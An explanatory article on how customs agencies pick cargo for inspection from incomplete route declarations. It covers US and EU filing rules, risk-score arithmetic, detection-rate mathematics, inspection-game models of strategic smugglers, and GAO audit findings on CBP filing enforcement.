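# Risk targeting with incomplete route data: container screening, AI chips, computing use and model weights

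## How declarations are used to choose cargo for inspection

Customs agencies do not have the staff to open every container. About 12.1 million arrived at US seaports in 2015, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Supply Chain Security* (2017). Traders and carriers must file records about their shipments, called declarations, and officers use these and other information to choose which shipments to inspect. Customs services call this targeting. It depends on a description of the journey supplied by someone outside the agency, and that description is often incomplete.

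A container that came into Rotterdam shows how much can be missing. The World Customs Organization (WCO) is the intergovernmental body of customs administrations, and the WCO's *Paper on the use of container status messages wins ‘best paper’ award* (2016) gives two versions of the container's route. The authorities in Rotterdam knew of a trip from the United Kingdom to the Netherlands. In fact the container had started in India and gone to Turkey, then to Romania, back to Turkey, on to the UK and only then to Rotterdam. It had gone through four transshipments, the trade's word for moving cargo from one ship or vehicle to another at an intermediate place. If a leg is one stage of a route, between two places where goods are loaded, unloaded or moved to another vehicle, then the journey had five legs and Rotterdam had the last one. Before reaching Turkey the cargo had also sat aboard during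 calls at Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, Salalah in Oman and Damietta in Egypt. (Researchers at the European Commission recovered all this from shipping lines' own records.)

This could have happened without anyone lying. The WCO alleges no offence and does not explain why Rotterdam customs had so little information, but the EU's rules on where declarations go suggest one possible reason. Under the European Commission's *ICS2 Operational guidance*, a manual for the current EU import system, the declaration goes to the customs office where goods first enter the EU. Goods that arrive from another part of the EU's customs territory, without stopping outside it, need no new declaration. Romania and Britain were both in the EU in 2016. If similar rules applied then, the declarations for the earlier legs would have gone to Romanian and British offices, and the North Sea crossing would have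 needed none.

The missing legs matter because officers look for warning signs that only the full route can show. The WCO's list of these includes suspect ports on the way, abnormal handling times and signs of a wrongly declared origin. When officers can see only a short trip from a British port, they have very little to check against the list.

### From booking to arrival

The US system is the easiest to follow in detail because GAO has audited it often. In a hypothetical example, a factory in Vietnam sells a container of garden furniture to a retailer in California. A small ship carries the container from Haiphong to Busan in South Korea, where a crane moves it to an ocean-going ship bound for Long Beach.

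Information about this container is split between companies from the moment of booking. The retailer may have bought its space from a non-vessel operating common carrier, a firm that buys room on ships and resells it to shippers. In that case the firm knows who the retailer is, but the shipping line may not.

The first filing is the ship's cargo declaration, which the carrier must send to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) 24 hours before the container is loaded in Busan. US Customs proposed this "24-hour rule" in August 2002 (Federal Register, 2002) and made it final that October. The current version, *Inward foreign manifest* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), also lets resellers of cargo space who meet certain conditions send their own part directly. The declaration includes the foreign port of loading, the container numbers and the seal numbers, according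 to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual. The filer often gets these facts from others, and the regulation lets a filer who cannot reasonably verify a detail submit what it reasonably believes to be true.

A second filing comes from the importer. CBP brought in the Importer Security Filing in January 2009, after Congress told its parent department to collect more data for picking out high-risk cargo. For goods bound for the United States the importer must supply ten items, again 24 hours before loading:

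- the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer and the party that will first receive the goods;
- the identifying numbers of the importer and the consignee;
- the country of origin and the tariff code of the goods;
- the place where somebody packed the container, and the firm that packed it or arranged the packing.

Importers depend on suppliers for most of this. One told GAO that it had stationed 23 people abroad to teach its vendors the requirements.

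Two of the ten items, the country of origin and the packing location, identify places at the start of the journey, and none lists the ports along the way. For the furniture, CBP would learn of Vietnam from the importer and of Busan from the carrier. An officer could infer that the goods had travelled from Vietnam to Busan, but not how or through which places.

Cargo that only passes through the United States requires a shorter filing of five items: who booked the space, the foreign port of unloading, the place of delivery, the party that will receive the goods, and the tariff code. These items describe where the cargo is going but contain almost no information about where it has been. The deadline is also looser for cargo that stays on board during a US port call. The filing may arrive at any time before loading, because carriers often decide to load such cargo at the last minute.

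CBP can act on these filings while the container is still abroad. Under the Container Security Initiative, begun in January 2002, it posts officers to foreign ports to work with the local customs service. The program covered 61 ports in September 2024, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). CBP officers cannot open containers there themselves, so they ask the host country to scan a container and, if the image looks suspicious, to examine it physically. If the host declines, they can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps the container off the US-bound ship, or flag it for examination on arrival.

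The carrier must send a stow plan, which records where each container sits on the ship and where it will be unloaded, within 48 hours after the ship leaves its last foreign port. If the voyage takes less than 48 hours, the plan is due before the ship arrives at its first US port. Because the plan covers the whole ship, officers can compare it with the cargo declarations to find containers that are not on any manifest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vessel stow plan* exempts ships that carry only bulk cargo, such as grain or oil, or break-bulk cargo, which is packaged but not in containers.

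The carrier must also forward its container status messages, which record events in a container's journey, such as loading or discharge, with the place, the time and usually the ship. It must send each message within 24 hours of entering the event in its own tracking system. The stow plan and the status messages are the "2" in "10+2", the trade's nickname for the whole rule. Of all the US filings, the status messages come closest to a record of the route. If the line that carried the furniture from Haiphong logged the transfer in Busan, the message would show it. But as the WCO points out, a container that stays aboard during a port call generates no message, so finding the stops at Jebel Ali, Salalah and Damietta took separate work.

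Before arrival, the ship's owner or agent must also send the US Coast Guard a notice listing the last five foreign ports the vessel visited. These ports show the ship's route, which is easy to mistake for the cargo's. The furniture was loaded in Busan, so it may never have been near the other four ports, and Haiphong might not appear on the list at all.

### From score to inspection

All the cargo data goes into CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS), software that builds one record per shipment and compares it with intelligence and law-enforcement data. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) describes how the score comes about. A set of rules checks each record for facts or patterns that could indicate a threat, and every rule has a weight. When a rule finds its risk factor, ATS adds the weight to the total. With x = 1 for a rule that finds something and x = 0 for one that does not, the score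 is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

CBP keeps the details of its methods out of public reports, but GAO describes in general terms what raises or lowers a shipment's risk score. Connections to known or suspected terrorists and invalid information raise it. Shippers in CBP's trusted-trader programme, who open their security practices to checks and get fewer examinations in return, tend to have low scores. ATS recalculates scores as data arrive or change, so a shipment's score can change while the ship is at sea.

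A sum of this kind treats a missing leg the same as a harmless one. If a rule looks for a particular port and nobody has reported the call there, x is 0, just as it would be if the container had never been there. Invalid entries can raise a score because the software can detect the error, but a plausible route with a leg left out contains no error for it to detect.

CBP sorts the scores into low, medium and high risk. In fiscal years 2009 to 2013, it rated less than 1 percent of arriving shipments high risk. After scoring, officers called targeters, who work in units at or near the ports, decide what to examine. They must review every medium-risk and high-risk shipment bound for their area. They look at which rules contributed to the score and who the parties are, and they search the web and public records. They can also run their own queries, for example to find all shipments of one commodity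 or from one country. Targeters at all six ports studied for an earlier GAO report, *Supply Chain Security* (2012), said they started with the score and chose what to examine based on further research.

This gives an officer some room to correct the software's score, whether it is too high or too low. Officers are less able to correct errors about the route than this suggests, because nobody has a reason to investigate a container with a low score and an ordinary-looking route.

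A high score normally leads to a hold and an examination, at minimum with radiation detectors and an X-ray or gamma-ray scan. Officers can waive the examination if the shipment belongs to a category that CBP policy exempts, or if they can state a specific reason why it is not high risk. GAO's example of such a reason is that the shipper's name matches an entry on a terrorist watch list but the shipper turns out to be someone else. DHS OIG (2015), the inspector general of CBP's parent department, found that the Houston seaport left nearly 60 percent of 7,192 high-risk shipments unexamined on one of these grounds in fiscal 2013. GAO concluded that CBP examined the vast majority of its high-risk shipments nationwide, though from data it considered inaccurate.

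If the furniture gets a high score and no waiver, it goes through a scanner in Long Beach, and officers study the image for anomalies. If they see one, the container may go to an examination station, where officers unload and inspect the goods. They seize contraband and release everything else. CBP policy also requires a radiation scan of every container, whatever its score, so that check does not depend on the declarations.

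### The EU system and the UN programme

The European counterpart to the two US pre-loading filings is the entry summary declaration, which covers goods for delivery in the EU and cargo that stays on board while the ship calls there. The deadline is 24 hours before loading for containers on deep-sea routes, and two hours before arrival for ships from nearby areas such as the Baltic, the Mediterranean or Great Britain.

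The EU has one declaration that several parties may complete in pieces, whereas the US has separate filings from separate parties. The carrier files the top-level data from its own contract of carriage. A freight forwarder that does not want to show the carrier its customer list can file the details of each consignment itself, and the importer can add the buyer and seller. Each piece includes the reference number of the carrier's bill of lading, which the EU's platform, the Import Control System 2 (ICS2), uses to join the pieces. According to *Safety and security changes in the transportation of goods*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), ICS2 gives traders one access point instead of 27 national ones. It began in March 2021 with postal and express parcels by air, and the EU set 3 June 2024 for the third release. After the risk analysis, a customs authority can demand more information,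 order a correction or, for deep-sea containers, forbid loading.

The EU form requires more information about routes than the American ones. It has one field listing every country where the ship stops on its way to its EU destination, and another for the countries the consignment itself has passed through, since the two can differ. The carrier must also file a new declaration whenever a ship leaves the EU, calls somewhere else and returns. In the European Commission's example, a ship enters the EU in Greece, goes on to Egypt and re-enters in Malta. The carrier must declare the cargo again for Malta, even though nothing has left the ship.

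The Rotterdam container would leave more of a record today because Britain is now outside the EU, so the last leg would need its own declaration. That declaration would have a field for listing Turkey, Romania and India, but the operator of a short-sea ship from Britain might not know what to enter there.

Both systems depend on officers who can interpret the data. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and the WCO set up their joint Container Control Programme in 2004 to develop that skill in states that want it. The programme offers training, mentoring and study visits to officers at seaports, airports and land borders, and encourages agencies to work with one another and with private firms. It does not add a filing requirement.

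### Three kinds of gap

"Incomplete data" covers at least three problems, though people in this field often speak of it as one. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

Uncovered traffic is traffic for which the agency receives no declaration, because none was required or none was filed. For example, from 2012 to 2015, between a fifth and a third of the cargo passing through the United States arrived without the five-item security filing. CBP chose not to enforce the requirement because the rule put the duty to file on parties who sometimes had little access to the information. The carrier's manifest may still have listed this cargo. Better scoring cannot help when there is no record to score. The remedy is to put the duty to file on somebody who has the facts, and enforce it. Until that happens, the agency needs a check that works without declarations, such as the radiation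 scan, or a second list of what is on the ship. The stow plan is such a list, and Coast Guard staff at CBP's National Targeting Center told GAO that they often find containers that are not on any manifest.

A missing leg is a stage of the route that does not appear in a declaration the agency has received. The Rotterdam container had four missing legs. Stricter enforcement against the filer does little to fix this if the filer carried the goods only on the last leg and knows nothing about the others. The agency needs to obtain the missing records, usually from another carrier or another country's customs service, and join them to the declaration. This is difficult because status messages can arrive out of order or contain mistakes, and ships change owners and share names.

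A false entry is a declared detail that is untrue. The standard example is a form that is complete and on time but names the wrong country of origin. Requiring more information does not fix this and may make it worse, because each new field allows another false answer, and an agency that counts completed fields will record an improvement. The agency needs evidence that the declarant did not supply, either from another party's records or from opening the container. Penalties also help, but they may fall on the wrong person. Under US law, a carrier that submits a false document can be liable for damages of $5,000 per violation on top of civil penalties, but the false information may have originated with a supplier two contracts away, where the carrier could not check it.

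The gaps overlap in practice because someone who declares a false origin has a reason to hide the leg of the journey that would expose it. Evidence about routes can therefore also reveal false declarations about goods, which is why the WCO lists wrong origin among the things a reconstructed route might show.

Route coverage is the share of traffic for which the agency receives a declaration showing the full route. A high filing rate does not guarantee high route coverage. US importers supplied the ten-item filing for 99 percent of the shipments that needed one in 2015, but those ten items do not include the route, so route coverage could have been far lower.

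### Why a high hit rate can go with a low detection rate

An agency checking whether its targeting works usually starts with its hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation. The public presumably cares more about the detection rate, the share of all violating shipments that inspections find. The two rates can differ greatly.

Imagine a port that receives 100,000 containers, of which 500 carry contraband. Officers inspect 100 and find contraband in 40. Their hit rate is 40 percent. A random draw would have managed half a percent, so they are doing eighty times better than chance, and they have good reason to be pleased. Their detection rate is 40 out of 500, or 8 percent. In general,

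detection rate = hit rate × (number of inspections ÷ number of violating shipments)

and at this port the last factor is one fifth. Even if every single inspection struck contraband, 80 percent of it would get through. The reverse combination is possible as well. An agency that opened all 100,000 containers, and overlooked nothing, would detect everything with a hit rate of half a percent.

Scarce inspections are thus one cause of the difference between the hit rate and the detection rate. Gaps in the declarations are another, and the hit rate does not reflect them. Suppose that 200 of the 500 violating containers travel on routes the agency can see, the other 300 do not, and all 40 finds come from the visible 200. If the number of hidden violating containers grows to 3,000 and everything else stays the same, officers still inspect 100 boxes and find 40. The inspection log and the 40 percent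 hit rate are unchanged, but the detection rate falls from 8 percent to 1.25 percent.

CBP's measures had this weakness when GAO examined them in 2012. The agency tracked the percentage of shipments targeted as high risk that contained a threat, and the percentage that did not. The second figure is 100 minus the first, and both leave out any threat in a shipment that ATS had rated low. GAO criticised CBP for applying the measures too rarely and for setting no target for them. CBP would have learned more about its hit rate by using them regularly. But to calculate a detection rate, an agency also needs to estimate how many threats went through unexamined, and it cannot do that from the shipments it already suspected.

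## What the mathematics predicts when declarations are incomplete

An agency can score only the shipments it has information about, so the overall detection rate depends on how many violations travel on other routes. A route is covered if the agency receives a declaration showing all of it, and uncovered otherwise. Let c be the share of violations on covered routes, r the detection rate on those routes, and u the detection rate on uncovered routes.

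Of every 100 violating shipments, 100c travel on covered routes, and inspections find a fraction r of them. The remaining 100(1 − c) travel on uncovered routes, where inspections find a fraction u. Adding up the finds and dividing by 100 gives the detection rate for all violations:

D = c·r + (1 − c)·u

At the imagined port, officers could see 200 of the 500 violating containers (c = 0.4) and found 40 of those 200 (r = 0.2). With u = 0, D is again 8 percent.

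The quantity c is the share of violations that occur in covered traffic, and it can differ widely from coverage, which is the share of all traffic that is covered. An agency can estimate coverage from its own filing records, but it can't count c that way. If 99 percent of traffic is covered but nine in ten smugglers use the remaining 1 percent, c is 0.1.

A hypothetical agency that is very good at targeting finds 60 percent of the violations on covered routes and none on uncovered ones. It considers moving some inspections to random checks of uncovered traffic, which would lower r to 55 percent and raise u to 5 percent.

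| Share of violations on covered routes (c) | D with r = 60%, u = 0 | D with r = 55%, u = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 10% |

The move loses four points when most violations are on covered routes and gains four when most are not. The net change is zero at c = 0.5, because r falls by as much as u rises. More generally, if r falls by a and u rises by b, the move produces a net gain when c is below b/(a + b).

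a and b will rarely be equal. If officers inspect containers in order of risk score, they would give up the lowest-scoring inspections on their list, which find the least, so a may be small. But b may also be small, because reaching u = 5 percent by random checks requires officers to open one uncovered container in twenty and recognise every violation inside. If the agency loses 2 points and gains 5, the break-even value of c is about 0.71. If it loses 5 and gains 1, the value is about 0.17.

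The formula is only bookkeeping, but the predictions in the table rest on some strong assumptions. The most important is that c stays the same when the agency moves its inspections. The table also treats a route as either visible or invisible, although a declaration with one missing leg still contains useful information. D leaves out deterrence, so it does not change if half the smugglers give up and officers catch the same share of the rest.

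### How much a missing leg weakens a risk score

Bayes' rule shows how much information remains when a declaration omits a leg of the route. After an officer sees a warning sign, the odds that a shipment is violating the rules equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the share of violating shipments that show the sign, divided by the share of honest shipments that show it.

At the imagined port, 1 container in 200 carries contraband, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 199. Suppose there are two warning signs:

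- The goods do not match the importer's usual business. This is true of 30 percent of violating shipments and 3 percent of honest ones, a ratio of 10.
- The container passed through a suspect port. This is true of 40 percent of violating shipments and 2 percent of honest ones, a ratio of 20.

If the signs are independent within each group, the ratios multiply. A container with both signs has odds of 200 to 199, or a probability of about 50 percent. If the leg through the suspect port is missing from the declaration, officers see only the mismatch, and the odds are 10 to 199, or a probability of 4.8 percent. That is about a tenth of the probability with the full route, but still more than nine times the port's average.

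This estimate is right only if the agency treats the missing leg as unknown. Software that records a missing leg as "no call at a suspect port" will count it as weak evidence that the shipment is honest. Because 60 percent of violating shipments and 98 percent of honest ones made no such call, a ratio of 0.61, the estimate drops to 3.0 percent.

A gap can itself be a warning sign. If legs are missing from 30 percent of violating shipments and 10 percent of honest ones, the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to 13 percent. The agency can use this signal only if it notices the gap.

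Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum with the same form as the weighted score in CBP's targeting software. A missing leg removes only one term from the sum. How much harm this does depends on how many other containers are candidates for inspection, because that affects the cut-off. A container at 4.8 percent is opened if the cut-off is 3 percent but goes through if it is 10 percent.

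### The square-root rule

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, screening passengers in proportion to their estimated risk does no better than ignoring the risk estimates. The same mathematics applies to an agency choosing which shipments to check.

Suppose that exactly one of N shipments is violating, and that shipment i is the one with probability pᵢ. The agency makes one check after another, choosing shipment i each time with probability qᵢ. It keeps no memory of past checks, so it may pick the same shipment again. If shipment i is the violating one, the agency needs 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach it. Averaged over all the possibilities, the expected number of checks is

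μ = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

Uniform checking sets every qᵢ to 1/N, which gives μ = N. Proportional checking sets qᵢ = pᵢ, so every term equals 1 and μ is again N. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, a blog post about Press's paper, uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for constrained minimisation, to find the q's that minimise μ while summing to 1. At the minimum, pᵢ/qᵢ² must be the same for every shipment, so qᵢ has to be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. The expected number of checks is then (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)².

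For example, suppose one shipment out of 100 has a probability of 1/2 and the other 99 each have a probability of 1/198. The square roots of these probabilities add up to about 7.74, and the square of that sum is about 60. So the square-root rule takes about 60 checks on average, while uniform and proportional checking both take 100.

The square-root rule needs fewer checks on average because it repeats fewer of them on the prime suspect. Under proportional checking, half of all checks go to that shipment. Officers find the violating shipment after an average of two checks if it is the prime suspect and 198 if it is not. Under the square-root rule, 9 percent of checks go to the prime suspect, and the averages are 11 and 109. In *Math against Profiling*, a short report in *Scientific American*, Matson explains that under this rule someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist as the average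 traveller should be screened three times as often. Press told the magazine that the rule would be hard to apply to people and that not profiling at all was more sensible. Applying it to cargo should be easier because customs software already calculates a score for every shipment.

A shipment assigned a probability of zero never gets checked under the square-root rule. This saves effort if the zero is correct, but if it is wrong, the expected number of checks needed to find the target is infinite. An agency makes this mistake when it has no declaration for a route and treats the missing score as zero risk.

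The agency in the example can avoid this mistake with few extra checks. If it makes a tenth of its checks completely at random and applies the square-root rule to the rest, the expected number of checks rises from 59.95 to 60.00, and no shipment's chance of a check can fall below one in a thousand.

Press also considered checks that sometimes miss the violation. If a check on shipment i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ. A shipment in which officers would recognise contraband only one time in four should therefore get twice as many checks as an equally risky one in which they always would. This supports spending more effort on shipments with poor documents, if poor documents make violations harder to recognise.

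### If the violator passes only once

The square-root rule depends on there being one violator, accurate probabilities, no memory of past checks and unlimited chances to check. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for cargo; customs, for instance, remembers what it has opened. In the 100-shipment example, officers who worked down from the most suspicious shipment and never repeated a check would need only 26 checks on average.

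Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected mainly to the assumption that screeners have unlimited chances to catch a terrorist. A terrorist with a bomb goes through the checkpoint once, so the aim should be to minimise the probability that he escapes detection that time. The best policy for that aim is to check only the people with the highest probabilities of being terrorists.

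In his example, one of 880 travellers is a terrorist, and staff can check 220. Forty travellers each have a 1 percent chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25 percent chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The terrorist escapes with probability 75 percent under uniform checks, 33.75 percent under the square-root rule, and 15 percent if staff check only the 220 riskiest travellers.

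The right criterion for containers depends on the violation. A single shipment of weapons is like Meng's bomb, while a smuggler who sends a load every month is closer to the case Press had in mind. If the violator in Meng's example comes back 20 times and the checking probabilities stay fixed, his chance of escaping every check falls to about 0.3 percent under uniform checks and 0.7 percent under the square-root rule. If staff check only the 220 riskiest people, his chance stays at 15 percent, because they never check anyone else.

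Checking only the highest-risk travellers also depends most on the probabilities being right. Under that policy the agency never checks 660 of the 880 travellers, so a violator who can get into that group will not be caught. Meng noted that terrorists might exploit any policy other than uniform checking, and that his simple model left this out.

### When violators learn the profile

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) centres its case against CAPS, the profiling system then used at American airports, on the risk that a group could learn to evade it. The paper argues that passengers can tell when they have received extra scrutiny, so if the profile stays the same for a long time, a group with varied members can learn from experience which of them it overlooks. They could not learn this under random selection, because it follows no pattern.

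They assumed that staff could search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search would catch a terrorist 75 percent of the time and ordinary screening 25 percent; they chose both figures arbitrarily. If all the thorough searches are random, the chance of catching the terrorist is

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

Profiling selects 6 percent of passengers by profile and another 2 percent at random. If the profile flags the terrorist with probability f, the chance of catching him is 26 percent plus half of f. The two systems are equally likely to catch him when f is 6 percent, the same rate at which the profile flags passengers overall. So profiling helps only if it flags terrorists more often than it flags everyone else. Once a group has fully learned the profile, f is zero and the chance of catching the terrorist falls to 26 percent.

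Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that a system of this kind is bound to be less secure than random selection, but their numbers support a weaker claim. Compared with random selection, a profile that terrorists have fully learned lowers the share caught by three percentage points, while one that still flags 30 percent of them raises it by twelve. The conclusion holds only if violators have the means to learn the profile and it does not change in the meantime. If an agency revises its rules frequently, what violators have learned goes out of date, and the random share of inspections limits the damage.

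They found a much larger gain from improving the ordinary screening that everyone goes through. If ordinary screening caught 40 percent of terrorists instead of 25, the random system would catch 42.8 percent. For cargo, the equivalent is a check on every container, such as CBP's radiation scan.

### When violators choose the route

Incomplete declarations can help violators even if nobody ever learns the profile. Violators who know that a route is uncovered can use it, and c then depends on how the agency inspects. Rothenstein and Zamir, who studied environmental inspections, made the general point that an inspector faces strategic rather than natural uncertainty, because the other side chooses whether to break the rules. A probability estimated under one inspection policy may therefore be wrong under the next.

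Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines these as models in which an inspector verifies that another party obeys legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if they happen anyway, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) assumes that smugglers act strategically, and contrasts this with an earlier model by Grant and colleagues in which they act at random.

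We can model the agency in the table as a player in a simple game. For each percentage point of detection it gave up on covered routes, it gained one on uncovered routes. Suppose this trade-off always holds, so that r + u = 60 percent. Suppose also that violators know both rates, the routes cost the same, and each violator picks the route with the lower detection rate.

If the agency keeps r = 60 percent and u = 0, every violator uses uncovered routes and D is zero. With r = 55 percent and u = 5 percent, they all still use uncovered routes, and D is 5 percent. The agency does best by setting both rates to 30 percent, because D is then 30 percent whichever routes violators choose.

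The game is in equilibrium when violators also split evenly between the routes, because neither side can then do better by changing only its own behaviour. If more violators used covered routes, the agency would do better to move inspections there. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that inspection games typically have a mixed equilibrium like this, in which each player chooses between options with set probabilities.

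The outcome depends heavily on the exchange rate between detection on covered and uncovered routes. Uncovered traffic is usually harder to inspect well because officers have no scores to guide them. If each percentage point of detection given up on covered routes adds only a fifth of a point on uncovered ones, the two detection rates are equal at 10 percent, and in equilibrium five in six violations travel on uncovered routes. Requiring declarations for that traffic can raise the detection rate on every route, because the agency no longer has to use so many inspections on traffic without scores.

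The agency can find the equal split without knowing c, which is useful because the agency never learns about most of the violations it misses. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) contains a related result for an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the other side can count the inspections. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on whether a violation occurred in a period without an inspection.

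The agency can also announce the split without doing any worse in the route game, as long as it reveals only the rates and not which containers officers will open. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it.

Real agencies face more than two routes and make mistakes when they inspect. Game theorists have studied both complications, largely because of nuclear safeguards. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes a model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which one inspector divides effort between two inspectees and an inspection can miss a violation. A later version extends the model to many countries, each with several facilities.

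### When switching routes is expensive

The route game is pessimistic because switching costs nothing. In reality an uncovered route may be slower or need new partners. Let L be what a violator loses if caught and e the extra cost of the uncovered route. He stays on the covered route as long as the expected saving from switching is no more than the cost:

(r − u) × L ≤ e

Targeting that leaves some routes uncovered therefore keeps violators on covered routes when e/L, the extra cost of an uncovered route divided by the loss if caught, is at least the difference between the two detection rates. If a smuggler would lose $100,000, detection rates of 60 percent on covered routes and zero on uncovered ones deter switching only if the uncovered route costs at least $60,000 more. With rates of 55 and 5 percent, an extra $50,000 is enough. So random checks on uncovered traffic help keep violators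 on covered routes, in addition to whatever they find.

If switching costs an extra $20,000, the agency can set r just under 40 percent and u just over 20 percent. Violators then stay on covered routes, and D is almost 40 percent, compared with 30 percent when switching is free.

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, adds the size of the business to this picture. In his model an importer chooses between two ways of evading import duty. Each has a fixed cost F, for things like forged documents or a front company, and a variable cost that rises with the square of the share of goods smuggled. Write t for the tariff rate, M for the importer's volume of imports and g for the size of the variable cost. An importer who smuggles a share x of the goods gains

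t·M·x − g·x² − F

The best share is x = tM/(2g), which gives a net gain of (tM)²/(4g) − F. Now suppose that method 2 has the higher fixed cost and the lower variable cost. Comparing the two gains shows that switching from method 1 to method 2 pays when

tM > 2 × √[ g₁g₂(F₂ − F₁) / (g₁ − g₂) ]

The left side is the total duty on the firm's imports, so large importers of heavily taxed goods switch first. Stricter enforcement against method 1 raises g₁ and lowers the threshold. If the extra fixed cost is $20,000 and g₂ is $400,000, raising g₁ from $450,000 to $600,000 lowers the threshold from about $537,000 in duties to about $310,000. Importers whose duties fall between those two figures now find it worth switching, as many did after the Philippine customs reform that Yang studied.

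Once a firm has paid the fixed cost of switching methods, that cost no longer deters it. The firm may even smuggle a larger share of its goods than before if the new method's variable cost is lower than the old method's was before the crackdown. A fixed cost therefore does most to keep partial targeting effective against small or occasional violators.

Smugglers also differ in skill, and officials may take bribes. Kim and Tajima (2022), in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, combined a formal model with archives on opium smuggling in Southeast Asia. In their model, skilled smugglers can profitably make their own unofficial routes around the controls. Less skilled smugglers cannot, so stricter enforcement deters them and total smuggling falls. But if officials at the authorized crossings collude, the less skilled smugglers bribe them to get through, and stricter enforcement changes the route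 without reducing the volume. In that case, a high detection rate on paper at a covered crossing does little to reduce smuggling.

### How many random checks are enough

Random checks of a class of traffic can also show how common violations are in it, which scores cannot do. Suppose a fraction v of shipments is violating and officers check n of them at random, recognising every violation. The probability that they find nothing is (1 − v)ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent when v is 0.1 percent and n is 3,000. So if 3,000 random checks find no violation, the agency can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1 percent.

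In general, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence after n clean checks is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 4,600 clean checks.

Finding no violations is weaker evidence of a low violation rate when inspectors can miss them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before accepting a finding of zero. If officers recognise only half of the violations in the containers they open, 3,000 checks that find nothing give an upper limit of 0.2 percent on the violation rate.

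The sample must also come from the traffic being assessed. If 5 percent of containers travel on uncovered routes, a random sample of 3,000 from the whole port will include about 150 of them. A clean result for those 150 shows only that the violation rate on uncovered routes is below 2 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, officers need a clean result from 3,000 containers drawn from those routes alone, which requires some list of that traffic, such as a stow plan.

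Even 0.1 percent can be a lot of containers: at US seaports in 2015, it would have been about 12,100.

Small agencies face a harder problem. If the imagined port used all 100 of its inspections for random checks and found nothing, it could conclude only that fewer than 3 percent of its 100,000 containers, or 3,000, carry contraband. With 3,000 random checks, it would expect to find about 15 of its 500 violating containers. From those 15 finds, it could estimate the total at between 280 and 825, which would mean that its 40 targeted finds were between about 5 and 14 percent of all violating containers.

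## What audits of container-targeting programmes found

GAO has been auditing CBP's cargo targeting since 2004. Its 2012 audit found that CBP had used a new set of scoring rules for 18 months without measuring how well they worked. In 2017 it found that CBP could not tell how complete its records of container movements were.

### Filing rates and enforcement

Between 2012 and 2015, 36.1 million bills of lading (a carrier's document for one shipment) needed the ten-item filing. For its 2017 audit, GAO calculated the share that had one, and did the same for the five-item filing, which covers cargo in transit to other countries. The last column shows the number of holds, which stop a shipment from leaving the port because the ten-item filing is missing.

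| Year | US-bound cargo with a filing | In-transit cargo with a filing | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 95.5% | 68.5% | 198 |
| 2013 | 96.9% | 78.5% | 29,745 |
| 2014 | 98.5% | 80.1% | 84,989 |
| 2015 | 98.8% | 79.9% | 65,801 |

The filing rate for US-bound cargo barely changed until the middle of 2013. CBP officials suspected that some importers had grown complacent because nobody was punishing them. On 9 July 2013, CBP began full enforcement by letting its port units claim damages for missing filings, and the units began to use holds much more often. Using a statistical model, GAO estimated that the filing rate rose from 95.9 percent the day before to 97.6 percent a month later.

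If enforcement caused the rise, holds seem to have mattered more than damages claims, because units issued only 67 claims from 2013 through 2015. At two ports where the local unit relied mostly on claims, the filing rate was about 95 percent both before and after the change. But the rate also rose at a port whose unit took almost no action against importers, which GAO took as a sign that the national policy was a deterrent by itself. That port's rate was still 2 to 15 percentage points below those of the other ports GAO visited. GAO declined to credit any particular measure. CBP had changed the policy at every port on the same day, so there were no unaffected ports for comparison.

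Some places therefore do worse than the national average, which matters if violators can choose where to land their goods. Even at the average rate, about 110,000 shipments arrived in 2015 with no ten-item filing, assuming a quarter of the 36.1 million shipments came that year.

Two other limits on the 99 percent figure seem more serious to me than the missing 1 percent suggests.

The filing is due 24 hours before loading, but CBP had no record of loading times. It used the ship's departure time instead, which carriers did not always report accurately. GAO could not work out how many filings were on time. A filing made while the ship was at sea could count towards the 99 percent, even though it was too late for a "do not load" order.

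The filings may also be inaccurate. GAO found a small number with a missing or invalid code for the country of origin, and in December 2016 CBP changed its software to reject them. The software still accepts a false entry if it names a real country. A better test is whether the filings are consistent with the customs entries that importers submit later. GAO examined this too, but the public version of the audit omits the results because CBP classed them as sensitive.

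### Why in-transit cargo lagged

The filing rate for in-transit cargo rose from 61 percent in June 2012 to 77 percent that December, then stayed between about 75 and 83 percent for three years. CBP was not enforcing the filing requirement, and port units did not search for shipments that lacked the filing.

CBP held back because the rule often required the filing to come from a party that lacked the information. For cargo that stays on board during a US port call, the filer was the ship's carrier, which frequently did not have the five items if a reseller of cargo space had made the booking.

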